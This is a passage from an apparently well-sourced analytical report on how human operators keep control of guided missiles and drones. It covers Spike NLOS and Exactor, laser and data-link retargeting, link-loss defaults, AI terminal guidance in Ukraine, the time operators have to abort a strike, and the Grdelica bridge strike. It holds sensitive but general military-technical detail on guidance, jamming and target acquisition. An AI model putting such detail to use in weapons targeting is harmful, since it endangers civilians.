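Another reason is that the target may move during the flight. For example, a missile flying at 150 metres a second takes nearly three minutes to cover 25 kilometres. In that time, a lorry driving at 10 metres a second travels about 1.7 kilometres. Coordinates from before launch would send the missile to an empty stretch of road, or to whatever had since arrived there. With a camera, the operator can find the lorry again if it is still in view and within the missile's reach.

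Strict rules of engagement made the camera more attractive. Defense Update argues that the targets in recent wars lack the distinct signatures that recognition software needs, while a human operator can recognise them easily. That overstates how easy it is to recognise targets like the pickup. An operator can spot a machine gun on the back or a bus beside it, neither of which a tracker could interpret, but may be no better than the tracker at telling whether the men in the cab are fighters.

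Finally, the camera gives the attacker some evidence of what the missile hit. Both Defense Update and Flight International list damage assessment among its uses. Because the explosion destroys the camera, the video can show which door the missile was about to enter but not who died inside. In the South American demonstration, the drone supplied pictures of the destroyed targets. If somebody keeps the missile's video, investigators can check what the operator could have seen.

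Sellers cite these advantages to claim that the missiles limit harm to civilians. Rafael told Flight International that urban tests had shown the missile could hit "very difficult" targets with minimum collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property), but the article gives no figures. Lockheed Martin's product page, *Spike NLOS*, also presents the ability to alter or abort a mission as a way to limit such harm, but doesn't report how often crews have used it.

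The argument for the camera is strongest if the crew has studied the target before launch and uses the flight for a second check. Long-range shots may not work that way. Rafael sells software called Fire Weaver, which collects reports from sensors across a battlefield and automatically selects the best weapon for each target they identify. European Security & Defence, a trade magazine, reports that Rafael has connected it to Spike NLOS. The aim is to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. The operator may then first see the target through the camera of a missile already in flight, with far less time to inspect it than a crew would have before launch.

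Changing targets can create a similar problem. Before launch, a commander may have checked intelligence about the pickup and weighed the likely harm to people nearby. If the operator sees a second pickup during the flight and switches to it, nobody has had time to make the same checks. The control that lets an operator spare a bus also lets them attack something they have seen for only a few seconds. Orders could allow operators to abort or move the aim point freely but require approval for a new target, although getting that approval might take longer than the rest of the flight.

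### Britain's Exactor

The British Army's experience with Spike NLOS shows how much depends on the quality of the controls. In 2007, the year the RAF asked for a laser seeker on Brimstone, the Army urgently needed a weapon to use against rocket and mortar crews in Iraq. Think Defence says Spike NLOS was the only suitable missile available in time. Israel supplied 14 systems from its own war stocks, and by August a British artillery regiment was using them in Basra under the name Exactor. Think Defence puts the total at 600 missiles, but the two types it lists add up to 400.

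Half of those 400 were the Mk2, which had a daylight camera. The others were the Mk4, which had a thermal camera for use at night. The Mk2 had some success, but crews found it hard to control. Think Defence cites reports that the early versions were very fast, but adds that slowing the missile down would cause other problems in a high-intensity war. The operator's display also had much lower resolution than other equipment of the time.

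These faults matter for judging the safety claims. An Exactor operator in 2007 could in principle inspect the scene and change the aim point, but had to do so with a fast-moving picture on a poor screen and a missile that was difficult to steer. The operator might fail to notice a child, or might notice and still be unable to move the missile away accurately.

Exactor flew to a set point, and the operator then guided it over the last three kilometres. On a 25-kilometre shot, that is about an eighth of the distance. Think Defence gives no speed for the missile, but at the speeds EuroSpike quotes for Spike LR2, the last three kilometres would take 17 to 23 seconds.

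The Army moved Exactor to Afghanistan in 2009. L (Néry) Battery, which served at Musa Qala in the south, later wrote that it had used the missile "to devastating effect". The battery also claimed minimal collateral damage to local people and their compounds, but that claim covers everything the unit coordinated, including helicopters, artillery guns and mortars, so it is weak evidence about Exactor alone.

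Outsiders had almost no way to check. Peter Luff, a defence minister, was asked about Exactor in Parliament in 2011 but withheld the details on security grounds. According to Think Defence, the government first officially acknowledged the system in November 2014, when Lord Astor of Hever told the House of Lords that Britain had bought it from a contractor in Israel.

By then the Army had an improved version, Exactor 2, with a new missile that Britain had helped pay to develop. Its launcher was a trailer that the crew could operate from up to 500 metres away. A battery took it to Camp Bastion, the main British base in Afghanistan, in May 2014. According to an Army engineers' magazine quoted by Think Defence, the crew readied the missile many times but fired it only in the final days before leaving. The writer says everyone was frustrated but doesn't explain the delay. Strict rules or a shortage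 of suitable targets may have held the crew back.

Senogles (2020) judged in a RUSI commentary, *The British Army Must Extend the Range of its Precision Strike Capability*, that Exactor had been effective in Afghanistan but could not meet the Army's needs in Eastern Europe. In a 2021 paper, the government promised to keep Exactor in service and upgrade it later. Think Defence reports that the Army withdrew Exactor 2 in 2024.

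The US Army was adopting Spike NLOS at about the same time. In December 2023, an Apache helicopter fired eight of the missiles over five days at a test range in Arizona, according to Army Technology. Bazinet reports that the Army first fired Spike in Europe on 27 August 2025, from an Apache in trials at Ustka, Poland, where American and Polish crews hit targets at sea up to 25 kilometres away. American crews also fired it in the Middle East. A colonel there linked the event to defeating Islamic State, but the Army describes both sets of firings as assessments, so they are not evidence of use in combat. The officers Bazinet quotes praise the missile's reach, its lethality and the protection it gives the crew, but none of them mentions civilians.

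### The price of staying in control

An operator who guides a missile cannot do much else. In fire-and-forget mode, a Spike gunner can move away or reload as soon as the missile has launched. Reloading takes less than 15 seconds, according to Army Guide. A Spike LR2 takes between 31 and 42 seconds to fly its full 5.5 kilometres. A gunner who watches it all the way and then reloads would wait between 46 and 57 seconds between shots, even if the next target is already in view, and so would fire about a third as often as in fire-and-forget mode.

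That difference matters little when the target is one pickup at the edge of a village, but it could get the gunner killed when the target is a column of tanks. At Sebha in Libya, British jets fired about two dozen Brimstones at separate vehicles in a single salvo. Giving each missile its own operator would have taken about two dozen people, each with a screen.

Rafael lets a crew manage several missiles. EuroSpike's *Spike NLOS* advertises "salvo controls" and a hand-over function, but does not say how many missiles one operator can handle or how the crew divides the work. A person can examine only one picture closely at a time, so the other missiles in the air continue towards whatever their trackers are following. The mode therefore comes closer to fire-and-forget as each operator takes on more missiles.

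Training also costs more. Army Guide describes two simulators for the early Spike missiles. Soldiers use the outdoor one to practise on real targets, but only up to the moment of launch. They have to practise the flight itself on an indoor trainer. Live practice is expensive because each shot destroys a missile. A gunner may therefore have aimed at hundreds of real vehicles without ever having seen a real street through the camera of a missile in flight.

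Defense Update says the US Army was slow to buy camera-guided weapons partly because they demanded more skill. The Army preferred seekers that worked without an operator. Maintenance also takes skill. The electronics technicians who went with Exactor 2 to Camp Bastion needed six extra weeks of training.

The link is the remaining weak point, because without it the operator cannot see or intervene. EuroSpike, which sells Spike NLOS, calls the military frequencies the missile uses "immune to jamming", but its page includes no test results to support this claim.

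### Holding a laser spot on the target

Semi-active laser guidance also involves a person until impact. That person points a coded laser beam at the target, and the missile's seeker steers towards the reflection. The missile does not send back a picture, so the person sees the target through a separate sensor, such as a camera on an aircraft or a sight on the ground.

This view is steadier than the one from a missile because it does not rush towards the target, and it continues after the explosion. The person may also have watched the place for hours before anyone fired. But the view comes from only one direction, so a soldier on a hillside might not see a bus parked behind the pickup. A Spike operator looking down from above might see the bus but have only seconds to react.

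The person changes the point of impact by moving the beam, and the missile follows if it can turn far enough. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Tests IR&D GMLRS+* describes a test in which an artillery rocket with a laser seeker flew about 40 kilometres, found the laser-marked target and shifted its course by more than 150 metres to reach it. If a bus stops beside the pickup, the person can steer the missile into an empty field by moving the laser spot there.

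If the operator does nothing, a locked Spike continues to its target, whereas a laser-guided missile that loses its beam will probably miss and land somewhere nobody chose. Moving the beam therefore gives the operator more control over where the missile lands than switching it off.

Defense Update rates the typical accuracy of laser-guided weapons at about one metre, at least five times better than satellite guidance. It also lists several weaknesses. The person with the laser and the crew with the missile may be far apart, and they must agree on the target before the attack can begin. Stray reflections can disturb the seeker in towns, in forests and at sea. An enemy with the right sensor can also detect the beam and take cover.

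The spot also gets wider and less precise with distance. If the beam widens by 0.3 milliradians, for example, the spot is about 1.5 metres across at five kilometres and 4.5 metres across at 15, more than twice the width of a pickup. Some of the light then reflects from the ground or a nearby wall, and the seeker may steer towards those reflections instead.

Camera guidance avoids this problem because the picture gets sharper as the missile approaches. Defense Update clearly prefers it, and the article ends with Rafael's plans to make Spike cheaper and smaller. The article covers Spike's weaknesses much less, such as a tracker that loses its target or an operator who is busy with another missile.

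### New coordinates without a picture

Some weapons let an operator change their destination in flight but don't show the operator what is there. The established example is the Block IV Tomahawk, which controllers can redirect to a different target. The US Army has since tested redirecting smaller weapons in flight, and these tests show how much this depends on sensors outside the missile.

On 28 August 2019, an operator in a Chinook helicopter over the Californian desert used an iPad to control a Grey Eagle drone, which released a small gliding bomb. As the bomb approached its target, sensors on the ground detected a more important one nearby. A second operator, in a command centre, took control of the bomb and redirected it to the new target, which it destroyed. The Army news report *Smart sensor network helps redirect missile* (Sheftick, 2019) does not mention any pictures sent by the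 bomb.

The test changed both the target and the operator during one flight. The first operator had presumably looked at the original target before firing. The second had to rely on ground-sensor data about the new one, and Sheftick does not say whether that data covered people nearby. If the last person in the chain is responsible for weighing the harm to civilians, as Burridge held, that duty passed in mid-flight to someone who had not been involved in the launch. This made no practical difference on the weapons range where the test took place, but it could be decisive in a town.

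Lockheed Martin has since tried the approach on GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket that American forces fire from a truck-mounted launcher called HIMARS. The standard rocket uses motion sensors and satellite navigation to reach coordinates that the crew sets before launch. It cannot detect whether a target has moved.

For the first step, in October 2023, Lockheed Martin (2023) put a data link inside an aircraft instead of a rocket. The aircraft flew a path like the rocket's over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, while a transmitter called RIG-360 sent new target information to the link. Lockheed had developed the transmitter for air defence, where controllers routinely need to update missiles chasing aircraft.

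On 28 October 2026, the company announced that it had done the same with a real rocket, launching a GMLRS from a HIMARS at White Sands, redirecting it in flight and destroying a moving target. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Conducts Successful Test Redirecting GMLRS In-Flight With Datalink Package* reported that the Army was a partner in the test. Lynn's *A GMLRS rocket fired from a HIMARS at White Sands Missile Range*, the fullest account, points out that all the information about the result came from Lockheed. In its release, the company quoted no Army official and did not say what the target was, how far the rocket flew or when it received the new instructions.

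The timing of the last update matters most, because coordinates describe a place and the target was moving. If a lorry travels at 10 metres a second and the last update reaches the rocket five seconds before impact, the lorry will be 50 metres further on when the rocket arrives. A person or software has to predict where it will be, and the prediction fails if the driver brakes. We cannot say how well the system would cope with that without knowing when the last update arrived.

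*Боєприпаси HIMARS стануть керованими*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, adds that Lockheed has not disclosed the link's range or how well it resists jamming. Existing rockets would also need to be modified to use the link. So far, the company has shown that one rocket can receive a new instruction and act on it.

The same link could presumably divert the rocket by sending it the coordinates of an empty field. But if a bus stopped beside the target, the rocket would not send back a picture of it. A drone or a soldier would have to be watching, recognise the danger and warn whoever controls the transmitter while the rocket still had time to turn. A Spike operator can see the bus and respond alone, using a single screen.

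Lockheed says the link would also suit the Precision Strike Missile, a much larger weapon whose range UNIAN gives as 500 to 1,000 kilometres. Such long flights would leave more time for a bus to drive into the target area and for a warning to arrive. The company has not reported a test with that missile.

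## When the link is lost: jamming, optical fibre and self-guidance at the end

A missile can lose contact with its operator if an enemy jams its data link, a hill blocks the signal or its optical fibre snaps. It cannot wait in the air for the connection to return, so its designers or crew must decide in advance what it will do without instructions (the link-loss default).

### Four possible defaults

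Suppose a missile is six seconds away from a military lorry parked at the roadside. A bus pulls up in front of the lorry just as the link drops. The operator may have seen the bus but can no longer redirect the missile.

If the default is to continue to the last locked object, the missile now behaves like Javelin. Its tracker may stay on the part of the lorry that is still visible, or slip onto the bus. The passengers are in danger either way, because the vehicles are only a metre or two apart.

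A missile that continues to stored coordinates flies to where the lorry was. It won't follow the bus if the bus drives on, but if the bus stays, the missile explodes on or beside it. This default suits buildings better than vehicles, which may drive off.

The missile could instead search for an object that matches the target. With the lorry hidden, the best match might be a different lorry 200 metres down the road, perhaps one carrying flour. The bus passengers may escape, but the missile then threatens people the operator never looked at.

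Finally, the missile can fly to a harmless point chosen before launch, such as an empty field. If it still has time to turn, the passengers and the lorry both survive. The field has to be really empty and within reach, so a long flight may need several such points.

Only diverting the missile to a harmless point reliably takes it away from the bus, but armed forces have an obvious reason to dislike this option, because an enemy who can jam the link could then protect any target. If the missile is instead set to attack when the link fails, it will continue its attack even after jamming has cut off the operator's control.

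Timing is also a problem, because a link can drop for half a second and come back. A missile that turns away at once may waste the shot because of a brief dropout. Waiting two seconds for the picture to return, however, uses up a third of the time left to avoid the bus.

The default can also change during the flight. For example, the missile could crash harmlessly if the link fails before the operator marks a target, but continue if it fails afterwards. It would then never strike an object that nobody had picked, but the bus would still be in danger because it arrived after the operator marked the lorry.

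### SLAM-ER and Storm Shadow

SLAM-ER, a US Navy cruise missile, sends infrared video to a pilot, who picks a specific aim point on the target, according to Boeing's *SLAM ER loaded*. In 2002 the Navy finished testing automatic target acquisition, which adds a second computer to search the video for the target. SpaceWar's *SLAM-ER Becomes First Missile With Automatic Target Acquisition* (2002), which carries a Boeing statement, says the software can either point out the target to the pilot or guide the missile there by itself. SLAM-ER can also fly to its target by satellite navigation alone.

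Space Daily's *New Technology For Straying Missiles* (2002), relaying a New Scientist report, describes technology that let a pilot see that a missile was heading for the wrong place and redirect it. If the missile lost contact with the aircraft, it could select a target by comparing its camera picture with images from the mission planners. The Navy hoped the technology would reduce casualties from missiles that went astray or that crews had aimed at the wrong target.

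Only the second ability needs the new software, although the report credits the software with both. Redirecting the missile takes a camera, a link and a pilot. Captain Carl Reiber, who managed the programme, said "we don't tout it to be an autonomous capability" because the Navy needed pilots in the loop. Without the link, according to the report, SLAM-ER reverts to the fire-and-forget mode that the system was meant to avoid.

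This fallback is narrower than a search for any lorry, because the planners supply images for a particular mission. If the target is a bunker and a bus stops outside, the software may still recognise the bunker and guide the missile into it, because a good match confirms the building but doesn't show whether people are next to it.

Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile, attacks fixed targets that planners have studied in advance. Near the end of the flight, its infrared seeker compares the view ahead with a stored picture of the target. Second-hand accounts commonly say that the missile diverts to a preselected crash point if it cannot confirm the target, but they do not explain how poor the match must be for this to happen.

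Storm Shadow's crash point deals with the same problem as a link-loss default, a target that nobody can check, though it is not strictly one because no operator watches through the missile's seeker. If the accounts are right, it would protect people in a building that looked unlike the stored picture, but not people on a bus outside the right bunker, because the bunker would still match.

Barrie reported that McDonnell Douglas, then SLAM-ER's maker, also offered the RAF a related missile, in versions with and without a data link, for the requirement that Storm Shadow eventually met. Leaving out the link was part of a plan to add 200 kilometres of range, so a link can reduce a missile's range even if it never fails.

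### Jamming in the last few hundred metres

The war in Ukraine has made link loss routine, especially for first-person-view drones. CSIS's 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers, describes Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at an illustrative 20 metres a second would take 10 to 15 seconds to cover that distance. In those seconds the pilot would have had the closest view of the target and of anyone beside it.

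Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones. Even when the link works, CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds. At the same speed, the drone is then 40 to 60 metres ahead of the position the pilot's commands are based on.

CSIS describes a guidance system that some drones can use to hold their height, speed and direction while they cross a jammed area, so that the pilot can take over again on the other side. The system does not select a target if the video feed never returns.

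Front-line operators told CSIS that only 10 to 15 percent of missions with small, cheap drones succeed, although highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The RUSI experts estimated about one in five. These figures do not separate failures caused by jamming from those caused by poor flying or faulty parts.

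### Replacing the radio with a fibre

Like some versions of Spike, many drones now trail an optical fibre, so an enemy has no radio link to jam. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, dates their first large-scale use to August 2024, when Russia sent them against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region. He reports ranges of more than 30 kilometres and a very clear picture. The fibre also works behind hills and inside thick-walled buildings, according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*.

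The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) notes that armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades. The institute, an American research group, thinks Russia probably turned to optical fibre to avoid waiting for image-recognition software to mature.

Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This figure covers only the National Guard. A Ukrainian brigade fighting near Kharkiv observed that the Russians there still relied mainly on radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators, the Institute for the Study of War reported. But on 19 November 2026 a Ukrainian presidential adviser said that Russia had stepped up attacks with fibre-guided Molniya drones in several areas, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya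 drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

Fibre-optic drones cannot be jammed, but they may still fail to reach their targets. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, estimated that 10 to 30 percent of Ukrainian fibre drones reached targets up to 15 kilometres away. With 10-kilometre spools, up to 50 percent did. He put the Russian rate at 80 percent at up to 20 kilometres, based on intercepted radio conversations. Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* includes no independent check of these figures, and Babenko was criticising other manufacturers' products when he gave them. Even so, he had little reason to invent such poor results for his own country's industry.

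Fibre drones therefore also need a preset response to losing their link. Long flights regularly snap the fibre, and the crew then loses the drone, sometimes far from the target and with a heavy payload still attached, according to DroneXL (2026). The drone comes down wherever it is at the time. In March 2026 Tetyana Chornovol, a member of parliament and platoon commander, disclosed that the Ukrainian military had tested a fibre drone that also carried a radio link, which added about $60 to the cost. The pilot can continue by radio if the fibre breaks beyond the reach of jamming, but may lose both links if it breaks close to a jammer.

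Fibre also limits what the drone can do. According to UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber Optic Drones Be Stopped*, a longer fibre needs a heavier reel, which leaves less weight for the warhead, and fibre-optic drones are slower and harder to fly than ordinary ones. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a Ukrainian crew commander complained that few models were truly reliable and that there was always a queue for those.

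Demand has raised the price of high-quality fibre from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, citing the Financial Times, quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who said the fibre for a 30-kilometre flight could cost nearly $1,000. Some makers are choosing wireless control instead, which, unlike fibre, can be jammed.

### Software that finishes the attack

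The other response is to let the drone steer itself at the end. The pilot flies it until the target is in view and marks the target, which the onboard software then follows. Ukrainian forces call this last-mile navigation, and CSIS says it begins only after the operator has confirmed the target. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts, but if it fails, the drone continues to the marked object, which is the first default in the bus example.

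CSIS reports that this raises the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, and that one or two drones can do work that once took eight or nine. The second claim follows from the first, because a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average at a 12 percent success rate, and between one and two at 75 percent. The estimates come from interviews, including some with companies that sell the software, not from a controlled test.

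According to CSIS, current systems put the drone within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit a tank or trench but not necessarily the intended part. That may be accurate enough in open country, but it is less reassuring when the tank is parked against a house.

In mid-2025 many people close to the technology were unimpressed. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June that neither side was using AI drones on a large scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer reported poor results with front-line drones, especially against moving targets. The institute also described footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Even if the operator had chosen the target correctly, the drone would still have hit the wrong object.

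*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that small drones began using self-guidance on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex recalled a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said his unit "simply could not hit it" without the additional guidance. A British forces broadcaster cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* said that by May 2026, Ukrainian drones could keep their lock through heavy jamming over the last several hundred metres.

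These reports supersede the institute's judgement about scale. They are also good evidence that drone units find the software useful, but they do not show how often it follows the wrong object.

### When the software chooses the target

Ukraine's Hornet drones can reportedly choose a target as well as follow one. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites a BBC report that the drones identify and track targets by themselves after crews launch them towards a designated area. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine could send hundreds towards an area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto any Russian military targets they found. The crew chooses the area, much as an anti-ship missile's crew chooses where its seeker will search.

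Russia has tested something similar. The Institute for the Study of War described a drone that reportedly detects, classifies and selects its own targets without an operator authorising the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in 2025, in groups of two to six.

Reports often use "AI targeting" for both choosing a target and following one. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites the defence ministry as saying that onboard computers take over from manual guidance for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment. The software might be confirming an object the operator picked or selecting one itself. If it selects the target, any vehicle that matches its stored examples is at risk.

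CSIS describes one Ukrainian system that can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry. A drone could use that ability to avoid civilian cars or to attack them, depending on its instructions.

An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. In the same article, Irina Terekh, head of the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point, said that a human should make the final decision. She also described a system that can recognise its target and make the final approach during a long loss of communication. A human can make the final decision about such a strike only before the link fails, which may be long before impact.

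### Whether jamming makes the operator obsolete

A weapon that depends on an operator until impact will regularly fail if jamming regularly cuts the link near the target. This is the basis of the argument for self-guidance, and CSIS's figures suggest that the military benefit is large. But Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who formerly chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had turned out to be far more effective than AI-based targeting. The National Guard's 70 percent share also shows that a force can fight under heavy jamming and keep a person connected to most of its drones.

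Fibre does not reach far enough for every weapon. Sutea puts the longest range of a Ukrainian fibre drone at roughly 40 kilometres, far short of the 100 miles (about 160 kilometres) that Hornets fly. For longer flights, a force has to protect a radio link, accept that the weapon may abandon the attack if it loses the link, or let it continue without an operator.

Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 out of 100 drones after their pilots have marked a target. If all 60 divert to empty ground by default, the force loses 60 attacks. If onboard tracking completes the attacks with a 75 percent success rate, about 45 will hit. To judge whether those hits are worth the risk to civilians, you would also need to know where the other 15 drones landed and how many of the 45 attacks a pilot with a working video feed would have called off. The published success rates don't include this information.

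Jamming is a better reason to add tracking than to let software choose targets. If a jammer cuts the picture 300 metres from a tank the pilot has marked, the pilot has already seen the tank but loses the last 15 seconds in which they could change their mind. Tracking software then steers to that tank without picking a new target. Software that searches a road 100 miles away takes over the choice of target as well as the steering.

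Even tracking may be the wrong default in a village street, where a bus can arrive in those 15 seconds. A force that builds millions of cheap drones a year can usually afford to crash one in a field there and send another. A crew with one missile left and a tank column approaching would lose much more by giving up the shot.

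## How much an operator can see and do before impact

An operator with a working link can steer a missile into an empty field only if the camera shows the danger early enough. Companies that sell camera-guided missiles publish little about how many seconds operators have to react, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

### The abort window

The abort window is the time from launch to the last moment when a command can still change where the missile lands. On a 27-second flight, it might last 24 seconds. An operator who relies on the missile's camera can't use most of that time, because from several kilometres away a bus appears as only a few pixels on the screen.

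The useful part of the window begins when the picture is clear enough to show what the operator needs to see. From the time left until impact at that moment, you have to subtract:

- the link delay, which makes the picture slightly old and the command slightly late;
- the time the operator takes to recognise what has changed;
- the time the operator takes to decide what to do about it;
- the time the missile needs to move far enough away from the people in danger.

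If the answer is negative, the missile hits before the command can make enough difference, even with an alert operator and a perfect link.

### When the picture becomes clear enough

In the 1950s John Johnson, a researcher working for the US Army, measured how much detail observers need to make out military vehicles through a night-vision device. He compared each task with the finest pattern of dark and light bars the same observers could see, and expressed the detail they needed as a number of cycles (one dark bar plus one light bar) across the object's narrowest side. To have an even chance of being right, observers needed about one cycle to detect that something was there, four to recognise its class, such as a truck or a tank, and 6.4 to identify the type.

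A digital camera needs at least two pixels to show one cycle, so identification takes about 13 pixels across the object. If each pixel covers an angle *a*, measured in radians, it covers a width of *a* × *R* at a distance *R*. An object of size *s* then fills *s* / (*a* × *R*) pixels. Setting this equal to 2 × *N*, where *N* is the number of cycles needed, gives the greatest distance at which the task is possible:

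*R* = *s* / (2 × *N* × *a*)

Suppose each pixel covers 0.15 milliradians, which is 15 centimetres at a distance of one kilometre, and the missile flies at 180 metres a second. These values do not describe a particular missile. The table gives the distance at which each task becomes possible and the time then left before impact.

| Task | Vehicle, 2.3 m | Person, 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect (1 cycle) | 7,700 m, 42.6 s | 1,700 m, 9.3 s |
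| Recognise (4 cycles) | 1,900 m, 10.6 s | 420 m, 2.3 s |
| Identify (6.4 cycles) | 1,200 m, 6.7 s | 260 m, 1.4 s |

An operator might therefore notice a warm dot beside the target nine seconds before impact, but have an even chance of recognising it as a person only in the last two or three. Better odds require more pixels, so the operator has to wait until the missile is closer. A walking person may be recognisable sooner because of their movement. But recognition may also come later than these figures suggest, because Johnson's observers did not have to deal with a picture that expanded rapidly as they watched.

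A slower missile or a sharper camera would give the operator more time. Halving the angle each pixel covers doubles the identification distance, which gives the operator 13.3 seconds for the vehicle. But if the number of pixels stays the same, the picture is half as wide. With 640 pixels across, the original camera shows a strip 115 metres wide at 1,200 metres but only 25 metres wide at 260. By the time a person is clear enough to identify, a child running towards the target from 20 metres to one side is outside the picture.

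### What is left for a decision

If the link delay and the operator's reaction together take two seconds, 4.7 seconds remain in the vehicle example. In the example of the person, the missile hits before the command takes effect.

The missile also needs time to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration due to gravity, it moves ½ × 20 × *t*² metres off its path in *t* seconds. Shifting the point of impact by 40 metres, which may be far enough if the warhead is small, therefore takes two seconds. That leaves the operator 2.7 seconds to judge whether the vehicle beside the target is civilian, whether the strike is still justified and where else the missile can go.

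Aircrews expect to have much longer when they pick out a target before releasing a weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), the American manual for air attacks near friendly troops, warns that marking a target with smoke or gunfire 30 to 45 seconds before the bombs are due leaves "minimal time" for the pilot and the controller on the ground to make sure they mean the same target. With more time, the controller can check by asking which way the first vehicle is facing or how many people are standing north of it, an exchange that takes longer than 2.7 seconds.

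In *Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (2006), Berman, an Israeli air force major, built a mathematical model of an operator who has to classify targets in a limited time. Accuracy in the model rises with time and then levels off, and Berman treats further waiting as hardly worthwhile once the operator has made about 60 percent of the possible improvement. For example, if an operator starts with a 50 percent chance of being right and could eventually reach 95 percent, that point comes at 77 percent. Berman's basic scenario for a rocket launcher that fires and then hides allows one minute for classification. He based the model on assumptions about operators and did not test any, so it cannot show how accurate a real operator would be after three seconds.

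Crews can save some time by deciding in advance when to divert a missile. If the orders are to divert it whenever a new vehicle comes near the target, the operator doesn't have to work out whose vehicle it is. However, some missiles will miss their targets because operators diverted them to avoid an enemy vehicle.

### The train on the Grdelica bridge

At about 11.40 am on 12 April 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in the Kosovo war, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the bridge was part of a supply route for Serb forces. A five-carriage passenger train was crossing it on the way from Belgrade to the Macedonian border. The first bomb cut the second coach in half, and another bomb then hit the train.

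At least ten people died and at least 15 were injured, according to the *Final Report to the Prosecutor*. A committee wrote the report to advise the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on whether to investigate NATO's campaign. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) gives the reported death toll as at least 12.

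General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave the alliance's explanation the next day. The pilot had launched the weapon from many miles away and could not see the bridge directly. He was staring at the aim point on a screen about five inches across when, "with less than a second to go", he caught a flash of movement, too late to divert the bomb.

Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied NATO's video of the attack, argued in a technical report that whoever controlled the bomb had considerably more time than NATO claimed. He also thought the aircraft was an F-15E, which carries a weapons officer as well as a pilot, and that this officer aimed at the train deliberately.

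The committee thought it equally possible from the same frames that the operator was aiming at the bridge, not the train. The cross-hairs stay on the bridge throughout, and the train comes into view only while the bomb is in flight. In the last few seconds the aim point drops by a couple of feet, which hardly suggests that the operator was following a moving train. The committee did not settle the timing, but held that even on Wenz's estimate the operator had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability" to react, in a fast aircraft and with other tasks to do.

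Amnesty International cites a German newspaper report that NATO had shown the video at three times normal speed, which made the train seem to race onto the bridge. Jamie Shea, NATO's spokesman, told Amnesty that analysts sped up the tapes because they had so many to review. The faster playback does not fully explain the gap between the two estimates, because less than a second of such a video is still less than three seconds of real time. Clark may have been describing when the pilot noticed the train, and Wenz how long it had been visible, in which case both could be roughly right. Clark said that a pilot doing his job would be concentrating on the aim point, and a train coming from the side would reach that part of the screen last.

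The committee calls both bombs laser-guided, but it also quotes John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, who called the weapon "electro-optically guided", meaning it used a camera. His description fits a *New York Times* report, cited by Amnesty International, that the weapon was an AGM-130. This weapon flies by satellite navigation at first, and the crew can then steer it using its video picture. The type of guidance affects what the crew could have done, because they would divert a laser-guided bomb by moving the beam and an AGM-130 by sending commands over its data link.

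Seven or eight seconds may still have been too few to save the train from the first bomb. An AGM-130 carries a warhead in the 2,000-pound class, so it would have had to land much farther from the train than a small missile would. At the sideways acceleration assumed earlier, moving the impact point 200 metres takes about 4.5 seconds. Delay and reaction take another two, which would have left the crew 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to understand what they were seeing and choose another impact point.

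Amnesty International's criticism of the first bomb therefore focuses on what happened before launch. Amnesty argues that this aircraft or another could have flown over the area to check for trains, and that the crew could have waited for the train to cross. A train moving at 20 metres a second is 1.2 kilometres away a minute before it reaches the bridge, so whoever checked would have had to look along the line as well as at the bridge.

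Clark said the pilot realised that his first bomb had hit the train and that the bridge was still standing. He believed he still had to complete his mission, so he circled back and aimed a second bomb at the end of the bridge opposite the one the train had come from. By the time the bomb got close, smoke and cloud covered the bridge and the train had slid forward into the bomb's path. Clark called this "an uncanny accident".

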